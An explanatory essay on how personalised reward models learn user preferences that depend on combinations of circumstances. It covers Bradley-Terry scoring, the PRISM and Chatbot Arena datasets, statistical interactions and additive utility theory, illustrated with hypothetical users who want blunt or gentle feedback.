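# User values that depend on combinations of circumstances, and how personalised reward models can learn them

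## Personalised reward models and the data they learn from

A reward model is a program that gives an AI system's response a numerical score, meant to predict how much people will prefer it. Chatbot developers train reward models on people's choices between responses. They then use the scores to train a language model, a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), or to pick the highest-scoring of several answers. An ordinary reward model gives a response the same score whoever is asking. A personalised reward model also uses information about the user, so the same response can score high for one person and low for another.

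A hypothetical user, Nora, writes funding applications and asks a chatbot to comment on her drafts. When she has a week left to revise, she wants blunt comments, such as "the second page is padding, cut it". When the application is due this afternoon, she wants gentle ones, because she no longer has time for large changes. Her preferences are not unusual. In Emma Levine's experiments on honesty, published in 2022 and summarised by Chicago Booth, most participants endorsed lying when the truth would hurt immediately and be of little use later. One participant hoped friends would be truthful about an outfit while there was still time to change it, but not once the evening had begun. Nora wants tact rather than lies, but for much the same reasons.

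A *value* is a consideration that a person treats as important when judging options, such as candour or encouragement. A *preference* is a ranking of particular options, such as one set of comments over another. *Context* means the circumstances of a request that can affect which response the person wants, here the hours left before the deadline. Nora's preference flips with the context, though her values may stay the same. She could care about candour and encouragement equally on both days, but find that candour is no use to her at four in the afternoon.

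Cases like Nora's raise three questions that must be answered separately. The first is whether people's preferences depend on several circumstances acting together, or whether each circumstance shifts them by a fixed amount. The second is whether any setting of a given reward model's parameters could reproduce Nora's choices. The third is what information the model receives. Even a model flexible enough to represent Nora's preferences perfectly will get them wrong on deadline days if all it receives is the sentence "Nora likes blunt feedback".

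### Preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry model

Reward models learn from preference pairs. A preference pair consists of two responses, y₁ and y₂, to the same prompt x, with a record of which one the user chose. The usual way to turn such choices into scores is a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r(x, y) is the score of response y to prompt x, the probability that a person picks y₁ over y₂ is

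P(y₁ over y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

The function σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Suppose Nora has a week to spare, and the model scores the blunt comments at 2.0 and the gentle ones at 0.5. The difference is 1.5, and σ(1.5) is about 0.82, so the model predicts that Nora will pick the blunt comments about 82% of the time. The prediction depends only on the difference between the scores, so 12.0 and 10.5 would give the same result, and equal scores always give 0.5.

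Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. It does this by minimising a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the choice the person made. If Nora picks the blunt comments, the penalty is −ln 0.82, or 0.20. If she picks the gentle ones, it is 1.70, and training moves the two scores towards each other.

The Bradley-Terry formula yields a probability, so it allows for slips and changes of mind, but it treats them as random. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (2024) points out that the model allows for some noise in people's choices but not for hidden context or for people whose preferences differ.

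### How a shared model averages people

People differ in the feedback they prefer. In an experiment in *Selective (dis)honesty*, 58.9% of the people choosing a feedback provider for themselves chose an honest one and 14.7% chose a sensitive one. Suppose Nora has a colleague, Tom, who wants gentle comments whatever the deadline. If both judge the same two responses with a week to spare, Nora picks the blunt one and Tom picks the gentle one.

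A shared model must fit both choices with a single score difference, d. At d = 1.5, the penalty is 0.20 for Nora's choice and 1.70 for Tom's, or 1.90 in total. At d = 0, it is 0.69 for each, or 1.39 in total, which is the lowest possible. Training therefore pushes the two scores together until the model rates the responses equally, even though Nora and Tom each prefer one. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) describes the same outcome for one user who likes formal replies and another who likes casual ones.

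When the split is uneven, the model favours the majority's choice. If 70 people in 100 choose like Nora, the best single difference in scores is ln(70/30), about 0.85, which gives everyone a 70% probability of picking the blunt comments. A chatbot that follows these scores will give blunt comments to all 100 people. The model's predictions are then right 70% of the time overall, but wrong for every member of the minority. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Using Context Is Not Enough*, call this a systematic bias toward the majority.

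### Adding information about the user

The remedy is to let the score depend on a further input, z, the user representation: whatever the model receives about the user. The formula keeps its shape:

P(y₁ over y₂, for this user) = σ(r(x, y₁ | z) − r(x, y₂ | z)).

Now the difference can be +1.5 for Nora and −1.5 for Tom, and the model can predict both. Nam, Wan and colleagues (2025) test this in *Learning to summarize user information for personalized reinforcement learning from human feedback*, using an artificial population in which half the users prefer to talk about dogs and half about cats. A user ID alone would be enough to separate the two halves, but it wouldn't help with someone who wasn't in the training data. Researchers therefore use representations that they can build for new users.

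| Kind of z | What the model receives | What it might be for Nora |
|---|---|---|
| Demographics | Survey answers such as age, country and education | 41, Ireland, university degree |
| Persona | A short written description | "Likes direct, specific criticism" |
| Value profile | Scores or text on how important each value is | Candour 85, encouragement 60 |
| Learned vector | A list of numbers that a trained program computes | 0.31, −1.20, 0.07 and so on |
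| Past pairs | Earlier prompts, both responses to each, and her choices | Eleven drafts, with the comments she picked and passed over |

Some of these kinds of user data are built from others. Nam and colleagues train one language model to write a summary of the user from past conversations, and reward it when the summary helps the reward model predict that user's choices. Lee and colleagues use past pairs to compute a user's weight for each of several scoring functions that all users share. Both methods compress the user's history, and Wang and colleagues warn that compressing complex preferences into a single vector may lose fine detail. Past pairs keep the detail, but a model may not use it well. Wang and colleagues swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" labels on the past pairs in a model's prompt, so that the history described a person with the opposite tastes. About 86% of the predictions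 that had been correct stayed the same.

The notation r(x, y | z) includes the prompt x, the response y and the user z, but has no separate term for the situation. The model can take Nora's deadline into account only if she mentions it in the prompt or someone writes it into z. Otherwise, if half of her requests come on deadline days, her choices cancel out, just as hers and Tom's did in the shared model, and the model predicts that she has no preference about bluntness.

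### PRISM and Chatbot Arena

Most work on real users draws on two collections of choices, both from 2023. One of them, PRISM, has more information about the people who made the choices. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) describes 1,500 participants, born in 75 countries, who held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. Each participant first filled in a survey covering demographics, a description of their values in their own words, and slider ratings of how important they found qualities such as factuality or creativity. In the survey, participants also described how an AI should behave in general, and could name contexts in which it should behave differently.

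The researchers then asked each person for six conversations: two on anything at all, two on something that mattered to the person, and two on something controversial. Up to four models answered the opening message, in about 50 words at most, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software stored the position as a number from 1 to 100 but did not show it. The top-rated model then continued the conversation, offering two responses at each turn. Afterwards, participants rated their reasons for choosing that model. These ratings correlated only weakly with the importance ratings from the survey. Kirk and colleagues suggest this may be because of differences between conversations or models, or because of the design of the task. The weak correlation is a reason not to treat what people say they want in general as a record of what they will choose.

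Chatbot Arena is a public website, and its data are closer to everyday use. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes how visitors put their own questions to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. They can also declare a tie, or a tie in which both answers are bad. LMSYS, the organisation behind the site, released 33,000 conversations from more than 13,000 users, collected between April and June 2023. According to its *Chatbot Arena Conversation Dataset Release* (2023), each entry holds the two model names, the text, the vote, an anonymised user ID, a language tag, content-moderation tags and a timestamp. The dataset has no demographic or survey data, so a model can learn about a user only from that user's earlier conversations and votes. LMSYS counted the site's voters by IP address; if the user IDs were assigned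 the same way, some may each represent several people sharing a connection.

Neither collection was ready for testing personalised models, since most Arena users voted only a handful of times and many questions have one right answer. In *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025) therefore built PersonalRewardBench from filtered versions of both. They turned PRISM's ratings into pairs by comparing every response in a turn with every other, so that four responses give six pairs, and dropped pairs whose ratings differed by less than 10%. They then applied three filters. First, they kept only users with at least five pairs. Second, they used a language model to remove requests whose answers it judged reasonable people couldn't disagree about, such as sorting a list of numbers. Third, they had five language models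 predict each choice and discarded the pairs on which all five agreed, because the choice was either too obvious or probably a mistake by the user.

| After each filter: pairs (users) | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| At least five pairs per user | 10,092 (1,004) | 52,580 (1,294) |
| Reasonable people could disagree | 3,927 (353) | 26,663 (734) |
| Language models disagree | 1,338 (131) | 16,705 (723) |

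(Ryan and colleagues give the last PRISM figure as 720 in some places, but 723 fits their total of 854 users.)

Little data remains for each person. The median PRISM user has 22 pairs and the median Arena user has 7. The PRISM figure overstates how much the data covers, because the 22 pairs come from a median of five conversations, and six of the pairs may derive from just four slider positions. Ryan and colleagues observe that an Arena user with 15 pairs may have raised 15 different subjects, while a PRISM user has often given several preferences on the same one. The number of different situations matters more than the number of pairs for learning how a person's wishes change with circumstances, and these datasets have about five to seven situations per person.

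The benchmark then splits each test user's pairs by time. The first 50% are for learning about the user, the next 20% for checking what the method has learned, and the last 30% for the test. For the median Arena user, that means about five pairs to learn from and two to predict. Ryan and colleagues name two resulting difficulties. The first is that data are scarce. The second, which they call preference attribution, is that a choice does not come with its reason. Nora could equally have voted for a blunt response because of its bluntness, its brevity or the one useful fact in it.

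Both halves of PersonalRewardBench were still in use in 2026, for instance in *P-GenRM* (2026). For the newer, similarly named *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) had a language model write one response that meets a user's known criteria and one that avoids them. This makes the right answer much clearer than in a record of votes, but the user did not choose it. The benchmark also has only one question per user, so it cannot show whether a user's wishes change from one situation to the next.

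### How to read an accuracy score

All these benchmarks score a reward model by pairwise accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the model gives the higher score to the response the user chose. A difference of 0.01 between the two scores counts as much as a difference of 5, as long as it is in the right direction. Random guessing gets 50% on average, because each pair has only two possible answers.

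The methods that Ryan and colleagues tested on PersonalRewardBench scored between about 51% and 72%, which looks low compared with scores on other benchmarks, partly because the filtering removed the easy pairs. A high score does not necessarily reflect knowledge of the user, since the best model on Ma and colleagues' benchmark reached 75.94% in one subject area without any user information. Ma and colleagues attribute such above-chance results to overlap between personal criteria and what people generally like. In their human ratings, the rejected responses were also somewhat less helpful than the chosen ones.

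Perfect accuracy is not a realistic ceiling either, because people don't always repeat their own choices. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs of responses twice, three days apart, without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same response both times in 68.0% of 75 comparisons, though with so small a sample the true rate could easily be ten points higher or lower. If the true rate is 68%, each person has a stable tendency on each pair, and the two sessions are independent draws from it, then a model that always predicted each person's more likely choice would be right roughly 68% to 80% of the time.

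That calculation treats every reversal as noise, as the Bradley-Terry model does, but some reversals may have had causes. A person who wanted a thorough answer on Monday may have wanted a short one on Thursday because they were in a hurry, and a model given that information could have predicted the change.

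## What it means for factors to interact

A *factor* is anything that varies between choices and may affect which option a person prefers. When Nora chooses between two sets of comments, the factors include who she is, how much time she has left and how blunt the comments are. The *main effect* of a factor is its average effect across all levels of the other factors. Two factors *interact* when the effect of one depends on the level of the other. For example, a deadline and the state of Nora's draft interact if the deadline reduces her liking for blunt comments when the draft is finished but increases it when the draft is unfinished. They do not interact if the deadline reduces her liking by the same amount in both cases.

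An interaction is what remains of a pattern after subtracting the main effects, but it is easily mistaken for the whole pattern. Rosnow and Rosenthal (1995) describe researchers who found a significant interaction and then interpreted it from a plot of four group averages. Those averages also contain the main effects, so the plot does not show the interaction on its own.

### Effects that cancel

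In the Bradley-Terry formula, a choice depends only on r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂), so anything that adds the same amount to both scores drops out. If s(x) is an amount that depends on the prompt but not on the response, then

[r(x, y₁) + s(x)] − [r(x, y₂) + s(x)] = r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂).

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, point out that such a shift doesn't change any comparison between responses to the same prompt. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) proves that it doesn't change the predicted probabilities either. The same algebra holds when the shift depends on the user, or on both the user and the context, as long as both responses are shifted by the same amount.

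Suppose deadlines put Nora in a bad mood, and she rates every comment 20 points lower on a slider from 1 to 100. Her ratings fall from 80 to 60 for blunt comments and from 50 to 30 for gentle ones, so she still prefers the blunt ones by 30 points. To change her choice, the deadline has to lower her ratings of blunt comments more than her ratings of gentle ones, which means it has to interact with bluntness.

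Economists meet the same fact when they model choices between products or ways of travelling. The manual for the statistics program Stata writes the predictable part of person i's utility for option a as

V(i, a) = w(i, a)·α + z(i)·δ(a) + c(a),

where w describes the option, z describes the person, and c is the option's general appeal. The coefficient δ has a separate value for each option. When one option's utility is subtracted from another's, the person's characteristics survive only as z(i)·[δ(1) − δ(2)]. If δ were the same for both options, z would have no effect on the choice.

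The part that cancels still matters when comparing scores across prompts, for instance to pick training data from a large pool of responses. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tried this with HelpSteer, a dataset of responses rated by humans for helpfulness. They subtracted from each score the average score of other responses to the same prompt, which preserves the ranking within every prompt. This changed between 23% and 50% of the selected responses and made the selection less helpful on average for all six of their main reward models. A model cannot learn this part of the score from preference pairs, because it has no effect on which response is preferred.

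### Four ways a preference can vary

Any preference that changes with context is therefore already an interaction between the context and some feature of the response. It is simpler to work with the difference itself. Let D be the score of the blunt comments minus the score of the gentle ones, so that a positive D favours bluntness. For user u in context c,

D(u, c) = m + a(u) + b(c) + g(u, c).

Here m is the average preference across everyone, a(u) is how far user u generally differs from that average, and b(c) is how far context c shifts everyone's preference. The last term, g(u, c), is the part of this user's preference in this context that the other three terms don't explain.

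| Kind of dependence | Example |
|---|---|
| User by response, a(u) | Tom wants gentler comments than Nora in every situation |
| Context by response, b(c) | A deadline makes everyone want gentler comments |
| User by context by response, g(u, c) | A deadline makes Nora want gentler comments but does not affect Tom |
| Several context factors jointly | A deadline makes Nora want gentler comments on a finished draft and blunter ones on an unfinished draft |

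The first is a stable taste that a fixed persona can describe. A shared reward model can learn the second without knowing anything about the user, if it has information about the deadline. Learning the third requires information about both the user and the deadline. The fourth can occur in either b or g, because a combination of circumstances may affect everyone alike or only some people.

### Circumstances that add and circumstances that combine

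Ines, another hypothetical colleague, prefers blunt comments most of the time. Two circumstances each make her less keen on them: having an application due today, and having an unfinished draft. Her values of D are:

| Ines | Draft finished | Draft unfinished |
|---|---|---|
| A week left | 3 | 1 |
| Due today | 1 | −1 |

Her preference reverses in only one cell, where the draft is unfinished and the application is due today, but she has no special rule for that combination. A deadline today and an unfinished draft each lower D by 2, regardless of the other. D starts at 3, so it becomes negative only when both apply. If t is 1 when the application is due today and f is 1 when the draft is unfinished, her whole table is D = 3 − 2t − 2f.

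A test for interaction in a two-by-two table is to add the two cells on one diagonal and subtract the two on the other. For Ines this gives 3 + (−1) − 1 − 1 = 0. Zero means that the effects of the two circumstances add, without interacting.

How the time left affects the feedback Nora wants depends on whether her draft is finished, so the two effects do not simply add. When the draft is finished, she has her usual preference for blunt comments with a week left and gentle ones on the last day. When she has a week left but only an outline, she wants gentle comments, because harsh ones put her off writing. If the draft is unfinished and due today, she wants someone to tell her quickly what she must fix.

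| Nora | Draft finished | Draft unfinished |
|---|---|---|
| A week left | 2 | −2 |
| Due today | −2 | 2 |

The diagonal test gives 2 + 2 − (−2) − (−2) = 8. Every row and column averages zero, so neither circumstance has a main effect, and the formula D = 2 − 4t − 4f + 8tf needs the 8tf term to represent their combination.

Suppose the four situations are equally common and a persona describes Nora as someone who "likes blunt comments". She picks the blunt comments 88% of the time in two situations and 12% of the time in the other two, so a model that always predicts bluntness is right half the time. Giving the model only the deadline or only the draft as an input does not help. It needs both, and it must be able to do more than add their effects. A model that can only add them does best by setting D to zero everywhere, for an average penalty of 0.69, compared with 0.37 for the correct table.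 For Ines, always predicting bluntness is right 67% of the time, and the best possible predictions are right 79% of the time.

The even split depends on how often each situation comes up. If 80% of Nora's drafts are finished, the rule "blunt unless it is due today" picks the option she leans towards 80% of the time. A dataset with few unfinished drafts could make her response to deadlines look simple.

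Nora's table has the same structure as an example that Iakovlev and Liang (2024) use in *The Value of Context* to compare human evaluators with algorithms. In their example, a person's type is c if two yes/no attributes match and −c if they do not. An evaluator who knows only the first attribute expects a type of zero, and learning the second moves that expectation to c or −c. For Nora, c is 2, and the attributes are whether she has a week left and whether the draft is finished. Iakovlev and Liang contrast this with a type that depends only on the first attribute, so learning the second has no value.

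They prove that, under certain assumptions, the expected benefit of revealing a limited share of one's attributes falls to zero as the total number of attributes grows, and they do not conclude that more context usually helps. The main assumption is that the person has no idea how the extra attributes affect the result. Nora knows that the state of her draft matters, so the theorem is not an argument against telling the model about it.

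### Interactions that depend on the scale

Whether Ines's circumstances interact depends on the unit of measurement. Her four scores correspond to probabilities of about 95%, 73%, 73% and 27% that she picks the blunt comments. The deadline lowers the probability by 22 percentage points when the draft is finished and by 46 when it is unfinished. An analyst working with percentages would report an interaction that isn't in the scores.

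Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, raised this problem for psychology experiments that measure the probability of a response. Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, illustrate it with a 100-kilometre drive. Speeding up from 40 to 50 km/h saves 30 minutes, while the same increase from 60 to 70 km/h saves about 14. They call an interaction *removable* if some increasing transformation of the scale would make the effects additive.

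Nora's interaction is not removable. The deadline lowers her preference for blunt comments when the draft is finished and raises it when the draft is unfinished. An increasing transformation can change the distances between scores but not their order, so the deadline would still have opposite effects on finished and unfinished drafts. In an additive table, it would have to shift the scores in both columns in the same direction.

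A reversal survives an increasing transformation when the direction of a factor's *effect* reverses, and a negative number in the table does not by itself show this. Ines also switches from blunt to gentle, but the deadline shifts her preference in the same direction in both columns. Her switch proves that bluntness interacts with her circumstances, because bluntness raises a response's score in three situations and lowers it in the fourth. No increasing transformation of the response scores removes that interaction. However, her switch does not prove that the circumstances interact with each other.

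Some interactions fall in between, where a factor has an effect at one level of the other factor but none at the other level. Tom's indifference to deadlines would be an example. Wagenmakers and colleagues call these interactions borderline, because it is hard to establish that an effect is exactly zero. If Tom already picks gentle comments 99% of the time, a deadline that made him want them even more would barely change his choices.

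Comparing the sizes of the effects is a quick way to check whether rescaling could remove an interaction. *Buy three but get only two* states in its subtitle that the smallest of the three effects in a two-by-two design is always uninterpretable. An interaction must therefore be larger than at least one of the two main effects, or rescaling could remove it. Sampling error complicates this comparison in real data, and Dunn and Anderson (2024), in *The monotonic linear model*, offer a statistical test for removable interactions. The check matters in practice because Wagenmakers and colleagues found 66 significant two-by-two interactions in the 2008 volume of *Psychology and Aging* and classified only four as clearly crossing over.

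There is sometimes a reason to prefer one scale. The Bradley-Terry model uses the logistic function to turn score differences into choice probabilities, so anyone who accepts that function has a fixed scale. A model that used the bell curve instead would fit Ines's probabilities with slightly different scores, and the diagonal test would then give about −0.18 rather than zero. Preferences between gambles can also fix a scale. *Graphical Models for Preference and Utility* (2013) gives the example of someone who values being both healthy and wealthy more than the sum of the separate values of health and wealth. This person prefers an even chance of having both or neither to an even chance of having only health or only wealth, although both gambles offer the same chance of health and the same chance of wealth.

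### Additive utility and preferential independence

Decision theorists have worked out which rankings can have an additive scale at all. A utility function is additive if it gives each factor its own number and sums them:

v(x₁, …, xₙ) = v₁(x₁) + … + vₙ(xₙ).

The central condition is *preferential independence*. *Multiattribute Auctions Based on Generalized Additive Independence* (Engel and Wellman, 2014) defines a group of factors as preferentially independent of the rest if the person's ranking of that group's levels stays the same whatever levels the other factors take. If this holds for every group, the factors are *mutually* preferentially independent.

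When utility is additive, any factors on which two options agree add equal amounts to both sums, so they cannot affect which option ranks higher. Bouyssou and Pirlot, in *Conjoint Measurement Tools for MCDM*, give the counterexample of a diner who prefers red wine with beef and white wine with fish. An additive model cannot represent this preference because it assigns red wine the same value whatever the dish.

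Two factors can each pass the test alone but fail it as a pair, so checking them one by one is not enough. Suppose Nora always prefers accurate comments to inaccurate ones and short comments to long ones, whatever the deadline. Accuracy and brevity then each pass the test alone. But if she would accept a few errors for the sake of brevity only when the application is due today, her trade-off between the two depends on the deadline. The pair therefore fails the test, and her utility is not additive.

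Gérard Debreu proved in 1959 that mutual preferential independence is also sufficient under some further conditions, which *On Conditional Chisini Means and Risk Measures* (2022) sets out. The person must be able to rank all outcomes consistently, the factors must vary continuously, the ranking must have no sudden jumps, and at least three factors must matter. The additive utility is then unique, apart from the choice of zero point and unit.

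With only two factors, the ranking needs a further property called double cancellation, as *J. S. Mill's Liberal Principle and Unanimity* (2019) explains. Take levels a, b and c of one factor and p, q and r of the other. If a person ranks (a, q) at least as high as (b, p), and (b, r) at least as high as (c, q), they must also rank (a, r) at least as high as (c, p). If we write the first two rankings as inequalities between sums and add them, the terms for b and q cancel, which leaves the third ranking.

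Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa brought these conditions into applied decision analysis in a 1976 textbook. In a dialogue in *Measurable Multiattribute Value Functions* (2022), Smith asks whether mutual preferential independence, as Keeney and Raiffa discuss it, isn't enough for an additive function. Dyer agrees that it is, but adds that an analyst who measures each factor's value separately, without asking about trade-offs, also assumes that the numbers express strength of preference. The same seems to apply to a value profile with scores from separate sliders. Setting candour to 85 and encouragement to 60 does not show how much encouragement Nora would give up for a little more candour.

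The theory is harder to apply to reward models because it assumes that people can rank whole outcomes, including the circumstances, while Nora only chooses between comments. She never chooses whether her application is due today, so her choices cannot show how she ranks one situation against another, which is the part of the score that cancels. They can show whether she ranks blunt and gentle comments the same way in all four situations. She does not, and neither does Ines, so neither of them has an additive utility over bluntness, deadline and draft.

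Some models fall between a plain sum and a separate number for every combination. *Cautious Learning of Multiattribute Preferences* (2022) describes the *k-additive* model, in which the sum includes terms for groups of up to k attributes. Ines needs only pairs, bluntness with the deadline and bluntness with the draft, while Nora needs a term for all three together. The number of terms grows quickly with k. Ten yes/no attributes need 10 terms when k is 1, 55 when k is 2, and 1,023 when k is 10. Engel and Wellman's approach, generalised additive independence, keeps the number down by allowing terms only for chosen groups, which may overlap. For instance, a buyer of hard drives may care more about speed when the drive is large, without caring more about the warranty.

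Whether factors interact depends on which factors are listed, and a better list can remove an interaction. Bouyssou and Pirlot report that many authors blame failures of independence, like the one in the wine example, on poorly structured attributes. Nora's table becomes simple if a single factor records whether the time left matches the state of the draft, with D equal to 2 for a match and −2 otherwise. But someone has to discover that factor, and a reward model that receives only the deadline and the state of the draft would have to construct it.

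### Separating people, contexts and noise

The four kinds of dependence describe one person's preference at a time. To ask how much each contributes across a population, researchers split the variance. Harry and Feng (2026), in *Personas Are Not People*, a study of simulated populations, distinguish stable differences between people, the effect of the situation, the interaction between the two, and noise at each moment. In the simplest version, the strength of person p's preference in context c on occasion t is

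Y(p, c, t) = m + a(p) + b(c) + g(p, c) + e(p, c, t),

and if every person is observed equally often in every context, and the noise e is independent of everything else, the variances add:

Var(Y) = Var(a) + Var(b) + Var(g) + Var(e).

The interaction term is the person's result in a context, minus the person's average, minus the context's average, plus the overall average. Suppose that Nora and Tom both have finished drafts, and leave noise aside for the moment:

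| | A week left | Due today | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nora | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| Tom | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| Average | 0 | −2 | −1 |

With a week left, Nora's interaction term is 2 − 0 − 0 + (−1) = 1. The same calculation gives 1 or −1 for each of the other three cells. The total variance is 3, and the deadline, the interaction and stable differences between the two people each contribute 1.

Now suppose that each number comes from a single occasion. Nora's score of 2 might reflect that she particularly values blunt comments when she has time, or that she happened to feel confident that day. We cannot tell which from one observation per cell, because subtracting the averages leaves g + e. Repeating the measurement lets us separate the two. Two observations of the same person in the same context share the same m, a, b and g, so they differ only in their noise terms, and the variance of their difference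 is twice Var(e). Half of that variance estimates Var(e), which we can then use to separate the interaction from the noise.

Data of this kind are scarce. Harry and Feng use Reddit posts, three per person, each in a different forum, so no one has two posts in the same forum. They describe the variance left after removing the averages as person-context interaction, but without repeated observations it also contains noise.

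Harry and Feng also split the interaction into a part typical of a certain type of person and a part specific to the individual. The first part appears when, for example, people who distrust institutions react similarly to an official message. A short persona that names the right type could in principle convey this part.

A fixed description of a person can fail even when the person-context interaction is small. Suppose everyone in a population has Nora's table of 2, −2, −2 and 2. People do not differ, so Var(a) and Var(g) are both zero and all the systematic variance comes from context. Yet "likes blunt comments" is right only half the time for each person. The decomposition treats each situation as a single item, so it cannot show whether the effects of the circumstances within a situation add up or depend on one another. Showing this requires comparing situations that differ in one circumstance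 at a time.

### Interaction, change over time and inconsistency

Repeating a measurement requires recognising when the context is the same. TFResource's *Utility-based Choice Theory*, a guide for transport modellers, notes that some commuters with the same travel options vary their choice from day to day for no observable reason. Whether a reason is observable depends on what was recorded, so a commuter who drives only when it rains looks inconsistent to a modeller who has no weather data.

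Preferences can also simply change. Suppose that Nora gets comments on six finished drafts, alternately with a week left and on the day of the deadline:

| What is happening | Week | Today | Week | Today | Week | Today |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her preference depends on the deadline | blunt | gentle | blunt | gentle | blunt | gentle |
| Her taste has changed | blunt | blunt | blunt | gentle | gentle | gentle |
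| She is inconsistent | blunt | blunt | gentle | gentle | blunt | gentle |

She chooses blunt comments three times in every row, so the count of her choices can't distinguish the explanations, but their order and circumstances can. If her preference depends on the deadline, it returns whenever the same circumstance does. If her taste has changed, her new preference persists even when the earlier circumstance returns. If she is inconsistent, her choices follow neither the deadline nor the date. If all the drafts with a week left had come in spring and all the deadline days in autumn, a dependence on the deadline and a change of taste would predict the same choices.

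Systems that build user profiles from behaviour have to make this distinction with far messier data. To build *PersonaMem-v3*, a benchmark for personal assistants, Jiang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) infer preferences from more than a million social-media interactions. They separate enduring preferences from short-term intents, such as an interest in a city that lasts until the trip is over. They treat isolated contradictions as noise and repeated ones as a possible sign of change. For a long-term preference, they require supporting evidence with a score of at least 20, or 50 if the evidence is implicit. An explicit action such as a like counts as one point. Short-term intents need a score of only 3.

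These rules sensibly guard against reading too much into a single click, but a preference like Nora's does not fit either category well. Her wish for gentle comments is neither enduring nor finished, because it ends with each deadline and returns with the next. If deadline days are rare, her choices on them could look like isolated contradictions, but a record of the deadlines would show the pattern.

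## Whether context changes a person's values or only how they apply

A record of Nora's deadlines would show when she wants gentle comments, but not why. On the last afternoon before a deadline, she may care less about candour, or she may care about it as much as ever but have no use for it then. Psychologists and philosophers have long disagreed about which kind of explanation is right, though the philosophers mostly discuss moral judgements. Some think context only determines which of a person's values are relevant, while others think it can change how much a value matters, or even whether it counts for or against an option.

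### Stable values

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz, in *Basic Human Values*, identifies ten broad values, such as security and self-direction, that people in all cultures recognise. His account of how they guide choices has four parts:

1. A value is a general goal. Unlike a norm or an attitude, it does not concern one particular kind of action or situation.
2. Each person ranks these goals by importance, and the ranking holds across situations.
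3. A situation makes some values relevant and leaves others idle.
4. The person favours the option that best serves the relevant values, giving more weight to the important ones.

The same ranking can then lead to opposite choices. Suppose candour has an importance of 4 for Nora and encouragement an importance of 2, and that blunt comments are one unit better than gentle ones for candour and one unit worse for encouragement. Let D be her preference for blunt comments over gentle ones. When her draft is finished and she has a week left, both values are relevant, so D is 4 − 2 = 2. On the last day candour is irrelevant, so D is 0 − 2 = −2. These are the numbers in Nora's table, and her values have not changed. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (Poole and Jahanbakhsh, 2026) uses the same idea, multiplying each value's importance to the user by its relevance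 to the query.

The rest of Nora's table also fits if candour is irrelevant when she has a week left and only an outline, and relevant when the draft is unfinished and due today. If t is again 1 on the last day and f is 1 for an unfinished draft, the relevance of candour is 1 − t − f + 2tf. This formula still contains the product tf, so keeping Nora's values constant only moves the interaction into the rule for relevance, and a reward model still has to learn that interaction.

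Surveys show that the importance people report giving to values varies with the setting. For *Stable or Dynamic Value Importance?*, Howes and Gifford (2009) sent residents a questionnaire about a realistic conflict of values over an environmental issue, and found that their judgements of importance changed with the situation. In *The Role of Values and Ethical Principles in Judgments of Environmental Dilemmas*, Seligman, Syme and Gilchrist (1994) compared people's ratings of values as guiding principles in their lives with their ratings of values as guiding principles for the environment. The two sets of ratings related differently to environmental dilemmas.

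Schwartz could accept both results. When people rate a value's importance in a particular dispute, their rating may combine its importance with its relevance to that dispute, and on his account relevance should vary. The results would count against stability only if people reordered values that were fully relevant in both situations, and a rating does not show how relevant the person thought each value was.

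### Weights that change but keep their direction

A less demanding view drops the fixed ranking and holds only that no consideration counts in favour of a response in one context and against one in another. Candour, for example, always counts in a response's favour or not at all. Context determines how much it counts, possibly differently for each person. *Context Matters* (Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu, 2025) applies this view to robots. When a stove is hot, distance from it matters more, but the owner's preference for safety stays the same.

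For a single person, this view is almost impossible to tell apart from Schwartz's, because an importance of 4 at half relevance gives the same choices as a weight that has dropped to 2. Comparing several people in the same situations can distinguish the two views, provided that relevance is the same for everyone in a given situation. A deadline that halves the relevance of candour then lowers its weight from 4 to 2 for Nora and from 1 to 0.5 for a less candour-minded colleague. The weights fall by different amounts, which is a person-context interaction, but Nora still gives candour four times the weight that her colleague does. If the deadline halved the weight for Nora and doubled it for her colleague, shared relevance could not explain the change. A defender of stable values could let relevance differ from person to person, but the theory would then allow exactly the same choices as changing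 weights.

Nora's switch from blunt to gentle comments is no evidence that she now counts candour against comments, because the two sets also differ in encouragement. A better test would compare two equally encouraging sets, one more candid than the other. If candour never counts against comments for her, she might be indifferent between the two sets on deadline day, but she would not prefer the less candid one.

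### Reasons that reverse

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, the philosopher Jonathan Dancy defends the *holism of reasons*, the doctrine that a reason in one case may be no reason in another, or may be a reason for the opposite conclusion.

Dancy's argument starts with reasons outside morality. If something looks red, that is normally a reason to believe it is red. But for a person who has taken a drug that makes blue things look red, the same appearance is a reason to believe it is blue, rather than weak evidence for red that other evidence outweighs. Ordinary reasons for action can reverse in the same way. A law against something is usually a reason not to do it, but a protester may have a reason to do it because it is illegal. Dancy adds that nobody can say with confidence which reasons are moral, so it would be strange if moral reasons alone worked differently.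 He concludes that we should expect moral reasons to vary with context too.

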